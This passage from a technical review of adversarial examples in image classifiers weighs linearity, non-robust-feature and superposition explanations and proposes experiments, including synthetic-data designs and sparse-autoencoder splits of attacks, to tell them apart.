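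The two papers disagree about whether attacks on robust networks transfer to ordinary ones, and an early result from Goodfellow and colleagues fits the first paper better. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the attacks built on their adversarially trained maxout network, less than half the 87.9% error rate in the ensemble experiment, where every network had ordinary training.

Strong transfer between robust networks suggests a broader version of the non-robust-feature account, in which networks share predictive patterns in general, not only fragile ones. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to alter patterns that are harder to change, and other robust networks probably depend on the same ones because fewer such patterns are available. The interference account could explain the same result if adversarial training made different networks arrange their features more similarly,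 but nobody seems to have checked whether robust networks are more alike in this respect than ordinary ones.

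## Which experiments could tell the accounts apart?

In toy models, fragile patterns, interference and a linear response to thousands of pixels can each make a classifier easy to fool. To find out which matters most in an ordinary image classifier, an experimenter has to change one, hold the others fixed and measure how much harder the network becomes to fool. The table shows what each account predicts for three such changes.

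| Change | Linearity account | Non-robust-feature account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| More input values, same picture content | A smaller change per pixel is enough, unless the clean score grows as fast as the attack's effect | No firm prediction: the extra pixels may or may not carry new fragile patterns | No firm prediction: it depends on whether the network stores more features |
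| Fragile patterns removed from the training data | No firm prediction: it depends on whether the network's slope falls | The network becomes more robust, even with ordinary training | No firm prediction: it depends on whether the remaining features overlap less harmfully |
| Fewer features per dimension, same data | No firm prediction: it depends on whether the slope falls | Little change, as long as the network uses the same patterns | The network becomes more robust, if the lost overlaps had affected competing classes unequally |

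Most of each account's firm predictions are about the cause it favours, so an experiment that changes only one thing can support one account without counting against the others. For example, networks trained on the robust dataset were more robust, as Ilyas and colleagues expected, but a supporter of the interference account can reply that those networks probably stored fewer features. A better experiment would make two changes separately in the same kind of network, or measure something besides robustness.

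### Earlier tests of rival causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested several proposed causes in controlled experiments. To weaken linearity, they trained small MNIST networks with increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The networks' accuracy curves under FGSM kept crossing, so the researchers couldn't conclude that linearity caused the errors. Average confidence did differ clearly between the networks, so the researchers concluded that linearity helps explain why networks are so confident when they are wrong.

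They also tested whether networks are fragile because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, which forces a network to raise one class's probability whenever it lowers another's. They compared a softmax network with one that gave each class an independent probability. The softmax network lost accuracy faster below a budget of 0.1 and the other network lost more above it, so testing only one budget could have supported either conclusion.

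Other experiments changed the training data. Removing images that ten shallow networks always misclassified made a deeper network more robust than removing the same number at random did. This fits Nakkiran's finding that memorising wrong labels makes a network fragile. Networks trained on more digit classes were also easier to fool, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. Every account can explain that result, because each extra class gives the attacker another wrong answer to aim for.

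The most informative comparison used three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. The classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the first dataset, ordinary ImageNet categories in the second, and images of random pixel values drawn from different brightness bands in the third. A ResNet-50 was least robust on the styles and most robust on the brightness bands. Li and colleagues attribute this to geometry, because the distance between classes, relative to the distance within them, was smallest for the styles and largest for the bands. The non-robust-feature account predicts the same order, since an editing style is a faint pattern spread across a picture and a brightness band is a strong one.

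A defence that makes a network more robust doesn't prove that the problem it was meant to fix caused the network's vulnerability. The experimenter should also make the suspected problem worse and check that the network becomes more fragile. Few of the experiments on superposition in image classifiers include both tests.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of input size most directly, by shrinking the same images to four resolutions, but one of their networks complicates the result. The network built on CLIP always receives a 224 × 224 image, because the software resizes every picture. Without any defence, the squared pixel change needed to fool it still fell by a factor of 6.5 for food and 26 for the image generators from the smallest pictures to the largest. The factors were similar for the most robust networks, most of which did receive more pixels when the pictures were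 larger. Resolution must therefore affect robustness in some way besides the number of values the network adds up, perhaps through the amount of fine detail in the pictures. A clean test of the linearity account has to control both the number of values and this other effect.

### Synthetic data with three separate controls

An experimenter who builds the images can control input size, the fragility of the patterns and the amount of superposition independently. Suppose each image contains eight patterns, two for each of four classes. A pattern is a grid of +1s and −1s multiplied by a contrast, and any two patterns are perpendicular. The first pattern for each class is easy to see. The experimenter then makes three choices:

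- **Fragility.** The second pattern for each class has high or low contrast, but predicts the label equally well in both cases.
- **Superposition.** The network compresses the image into eight dimensions, enough for every pattern, or into four.
- **Input size.** The experimenter draws the patterns on a coarse or a fine grid, with the same contrast.

This gives eight combinations. After each attack, the experimenter recomputes the correct class, which is the one whose two patterns have the highest total contrast. This rule is a stand-in for what a person would see. The experimenter measures the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer without changing the correct class, expressed as a typical change per pixel.

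The simplest version of the linearity account predicts that the required change will shrink on the finer grid. The non-robust-feature account predicts that it will shrink when the second patterns are faint, whatever the network's width. The interference account predicts that it will shrink in the four-dimensional networks, even when every pattern is easy to see. All three effects could appear together, so the experiment should compare their sizes.

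In this hypothetical example, an image of class 1 contains class 1's first pattern at contrast 1.0, class 1's second pattern at full strength, and class 2's first pattern at contrast 0.8. The network scales its readout so that a second pattern at full strength always adds 1 to its class's logit. The clean logits for classes 1 and 2 are therefore 2.0 and 0.8, and an attacker has to close a gap of 1.2.

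*Faint patterns, eight dimensions.* The second pattern has a contrast of only 0.02, so the network multiplies its readout by 50. The best attack works almost entirely on the faint patterns, and the gap closes at a rate of

√(1² + 1² + 50² + 50²) ≈ 70.7

for each unit of typical pixel change. A change of 1.2/70.7, or about 0.017, is therefore enough. It lowers the faint pattern of class 1 from 0.020 to 0.008 and raises that of class 2 from 0 to 0.012. Both logits are now 1.4, but the total contrasts are about 1.01 and 0.81, so class 1 is still correct.

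*Clear patterns, four dimensions.* Now the second pattern has a contrast of 1. The network stores the patterns for classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions, and does the same for classes 2 and 4. The best attack changes all eight patterns equally and closes the gap at a rate of √8, or about 2.83. The attacker needs a typical change of 1.2/2.83, or about 0.42, which moves each pattern's contrast by 0.15. The total contrasts for the first two classes are then 1.7 and 1.1, so, as before, class 1 is still correct, although both logits are 1.4.

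There are no adversarial examples with clear patterns and eight dimensions, because each logit equals the total contrast for its class. With faint patterns and four dimensions, the required change is 0.012, so in this example superposition multiplies the vulnerability caused by faint patterns.

Faint patterns have a much larger effect here, making the network about 35 times as steep, but only because the chosen contrast is so low. The steepness of a single linear layer that packs its features evenly grows only with the square root of the number of features per dimension, so the layer would need about 1,250 features per dimension to match that effect. If some patterns in photographs are this faint, interference would probably have to build up over several layers to matter as much.

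None of these figures depends on the number of pixels. On a finer grid, each pixel's weight shrinks in proportion, so the logits stay the same. If trained networks became more fragile on the finer grid anyway, the cause would be something they had learned, such as a boundary tilted by overfitting.

The main confounder is that the network may not store the patterns as intended. A four-dimensional network could drop the faint patterns, in which case having fewer dimensions would make it more robust. The experimenter therefore has to inspect the learned weights in every combination and compare networks with similar clean accuracy. The easily seen patterns also need some noise, because otherwise the network would gain nothing from using the faint ones.

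Researchers have already run parts of this design. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension in their toy classifier, but all of its inputs were robust evidence. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi chose which features would be fragile, but also made those features unimportant. Elimadi also left out the extremes of sparsity. At 70% or below, models dropped most features under either kind of training, and at 98% or above, they kept all of them. The full design should cover the whole range, because an effect that appears only in the middle may be weak evidence about real networks.

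### A real network with less superposition

An experiment on a real network should vary superposition while keeping the data and clean accuracy the same. Stevinson and colleagues have already trained suitable networks. They gave ResNet-50 a final layer of 20, 30, 50 or 100 neurons and trained it on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was between 83.1% and 83.2% at every width, while interference between class directions fell from 0.16 to 0.05 as the layer widened.

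The missing measurement is the smallest perturbation that changes each network's answer, taken on images that all the networks classify correctly. An experimenter can approximate it by shrinking the perturbation when it changes the answer and enlarging it when it doesn't. Recording each image's clean margin and the margin's slope along the attack direction would also help, because in a nearly linear network the smallest perturbation should be about the margin divided by the slope.

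According to the interference account, the typical smallest perturbation should grow as the final layer widens. The non-robust-feature account predicts little change if all the networks learn the same patterns. The linearity account makes no prediction from width alone, but the ratio of margin to slope should predict the perturbation's size at every width.

The main confounder is that this design changes only the overlap between class directions. Even if the smallest perturbation stayed the same, hidden features in earlier layers could still be interfering with each other. The fine-tuned transformers discussed earlier, whose class order varies between training runs, have the same limitation.

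Testing the hidden layers is harder because researchers have no agreed way to change superposition there. Weight decay, for example, has served as a control for three different suspected causes:

- Li and colleagues increased it to weaken linearity.
- Stevinson and colleagues increased it to squeeze the representation into fewer effective dimensions, which should increase interference.
- Tanay and Griffin increased a similar penalty to reduce boundary tilting.

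If changing weight decay makes a network more or less robust, any of these could be the reason. They could also cancel each other out, which might be why the accuracy curves in the 2020 experiment kept crossing.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has a similar problem. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks trained on an artificial task, but also lowered accuracy. They suggest that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout would then change how the network stores each feature as well as how many it stores.

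They propose two interventions that they have not yet run. One changes the architecture to use softmax linear units, an activation function that might limit superposition. The other directly controls the sparsity of features in synthetic tasks. Any single method will probably change more than superposition, so the best approach may be to try several with different side effects. If changes to width, dropout and the activation function all reduced superposition and raised the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network by similar amounts, side effects would be a less likely explanation for the added robustness. Some of the changes should also increase superposition, to check whether the network then becomes easier to fool.

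### Superposition after training on rebuilt images

Another design is the comparison suggested earlier, which measures superposition in networks trained on the robust and non-robust datasets.

Crawford and colleagues have trained such networks on CIFAR-10, with these results:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 3/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
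| Robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The two networks trained on rebuilt images have similar accuracy on clean images. Their accuracy on adversarial images differs greatly at a perturbation size of 3/255 but not at all at 8/255, so the experiment should focus on small perturbations.

The experimenter would train several networks on each dataset, then fit an SAE to the same layer of each network, using identical settings, the same ordinary photographs and standardised activations. They would then measure the number of effective features per neuron and how much the overlaps between features matter. To measure the effect of the overlaps, they could add a small amount of each SAE feature to the hidden layer and record how far this moves the margin between two classes that don't normally depend on that feature.

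If fragile patterns take up space in the hidden layers, the network trained on the robust dataset should have fewer features per neuron. If the way a network stores features matters instead, adding an unrelated feature should change that network's margin less. If the causes are separate, neither measurement has to differ between networks. The linearity account predicts only that the more robust network should have a gentler slope relative to its margins on clean inputs.

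The way the datasets are built introduces a confounder. The visible content of a non-robust image is mostly unrelated to its label, whereas that of a robust image matches it. A network trained on non-robust images may therefore learn to ignore the visible content and store fewer features for it, so the two networks could differ in superposition for reasons unrelated to fragility. Training a third network on the original photographs would help to show whether this happens.

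The robust dataset may also keep too many fragile patterns, as Crawford and colleagues suspect. At 3/255, 40.3% of successful attacks on the network trained on this dataset looked like bugs, almost the same share as for the ordinary network (39.6%). If the two networks also had similar amounts of superposition, that might be because the dataset had changed too little.

### Splitting an attack in two

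The most direct way to compare interference with non-robust features is to separate their effects within an attack. In the toy classifier with four classes pointing right, up, left and down, the best attack from the first class to the second is (−1, 1, 1, −1). The part (−1, 1, 0, 0) changes the evidence for the first two classes, and the part (0, 0, 1, −1) works only through interference. Each part contributes half of the effect, and either one alone would have to be about 1.4 times as large as the complete attack to change the answer.

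An SAE allows a similar split in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. For an attack from class s to class t,

change in margin = Σ Δzᵢ · [(w_t − w_s) · dᵢ] + remainder,

where Δzᵢ is the change in feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and w_t and w_s are the two class directions. The remainder comes from the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The experimenter would first identify each class's own features, defined as the few that supply most of its logit on ordinary photographs of that class. One attack would use PGD with a penalty for changing any features except those of the source and target classes. The other would penalize changes to the source and target classes' features, so it would have to use the remaining ones. Sorting the features by how well they predict the target would be a mistake, because the second attack could then use only uninformative features,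 and a new network trained on its images would almost certainly learn nothing from them.

Each attack would supply a mislabelled training set with fixed targets. The outcome is how well a new network trained on each set classifies ordinary photographs. There are several possible results:

- **Only the images made with the classes' own features teach the correct labels.** Interference would then be a separate cause that involves unrelated features, much like the contaminated features discussed earlier.
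- **Both sets teach the correct labels.** The interfering features would then be useful evidence for the target class, and the two accounts would largely describe the same thing.
- **The interference attack rarely succeeds at normal budgets.** Interference in that layer would then contribute little to ordinary attacks.

The linearity account makes no firm prediction, because small changes to many pixels can add up whether or not they alter a useful pattern.

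The two attacks need the same budget and success rate. Otherwise, a model might learn more from one set only because that set's perturbations are stronger. The toy classifier is unsuitable for this test because an attack on the classes' own evidence also changes the correct class. Photographs, or the synthetic images with faint patterns, avoid that problem.

In the closest experiment so far, Crawford and colleagues found that new networks learned much more from ordinary PGD images than from images made by attacks designed not to affect similar networks (33.4% against 7.8% with fixed targets). However, the experiment grouped attacks by whether they affected other networks, not by how they worked. Attacks that use interference could belong to either group, because networks with similar feature arrangements would share the interference. Applying the same test for bugs to attacks that use only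 interference would show how far the two categories overlap.

This design could extend beyond everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues have already trained networks on medical images that were attacked and mislabelled, so the main thing still needed is a reliable way to identify the hidden features.

### Measurement problems

A network can appear robust because the attack fails to find a useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking. It affected the first attacks on toy models of superposition, whose ReLU outputs were mostly zero. It may also have affected a striking result from Li and colleagues. They replaced the final layer with units that compare the hidden activations with stored centres, which removed both the linear weights and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy levelled off well above that of ordinary networks. But these units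 respond very little far from their centres, so their gradients can almost vanish there. The only attack Li and colleagues used was FGSM, which depends on those gradients.

They chose this weak attack because a stronger one might have hidden the differences between their networks. Experiments that compare causes should instead use several attacks and take the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. These should include attacks that don't need gradients, such as Square Attack, and attacks built on other networks. If accuracy doesn't fall to zero or to chance as the perturbation budget grows, the attack is probably failing.

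Floor effects hide differences in the opposite way, because every network fails almost completely at the chosen budget, as the narrowed transformers did. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation solves this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did so by stopping each attack as soon as the answer changed. This search gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. The comparison will still be unfair if gradient masking affects one network more than another.

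SAE errors matter most when the experimenter divides an attack's effect between the classes' own features and other features. Suppose the attack moves the margin by 3.0, with 0.8 coming from the classes' own features, 0.7 from other features and 1.5 left unexplained by the SAE. That unexplained half could belong to either group. Measuring the SAE's error separately on clean, attacked and noisy images would show whether it works equally well on all of them.

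Comparing features between networks is also difficult, because separately trained SAEs may divide the same activity into different features. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one SAE jointly on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Unlike a count of features, this could show whether adversarial training replaces fragile features or adds new ones alongside them. The same method could compare networks trained on the robust and non-robust datasets.
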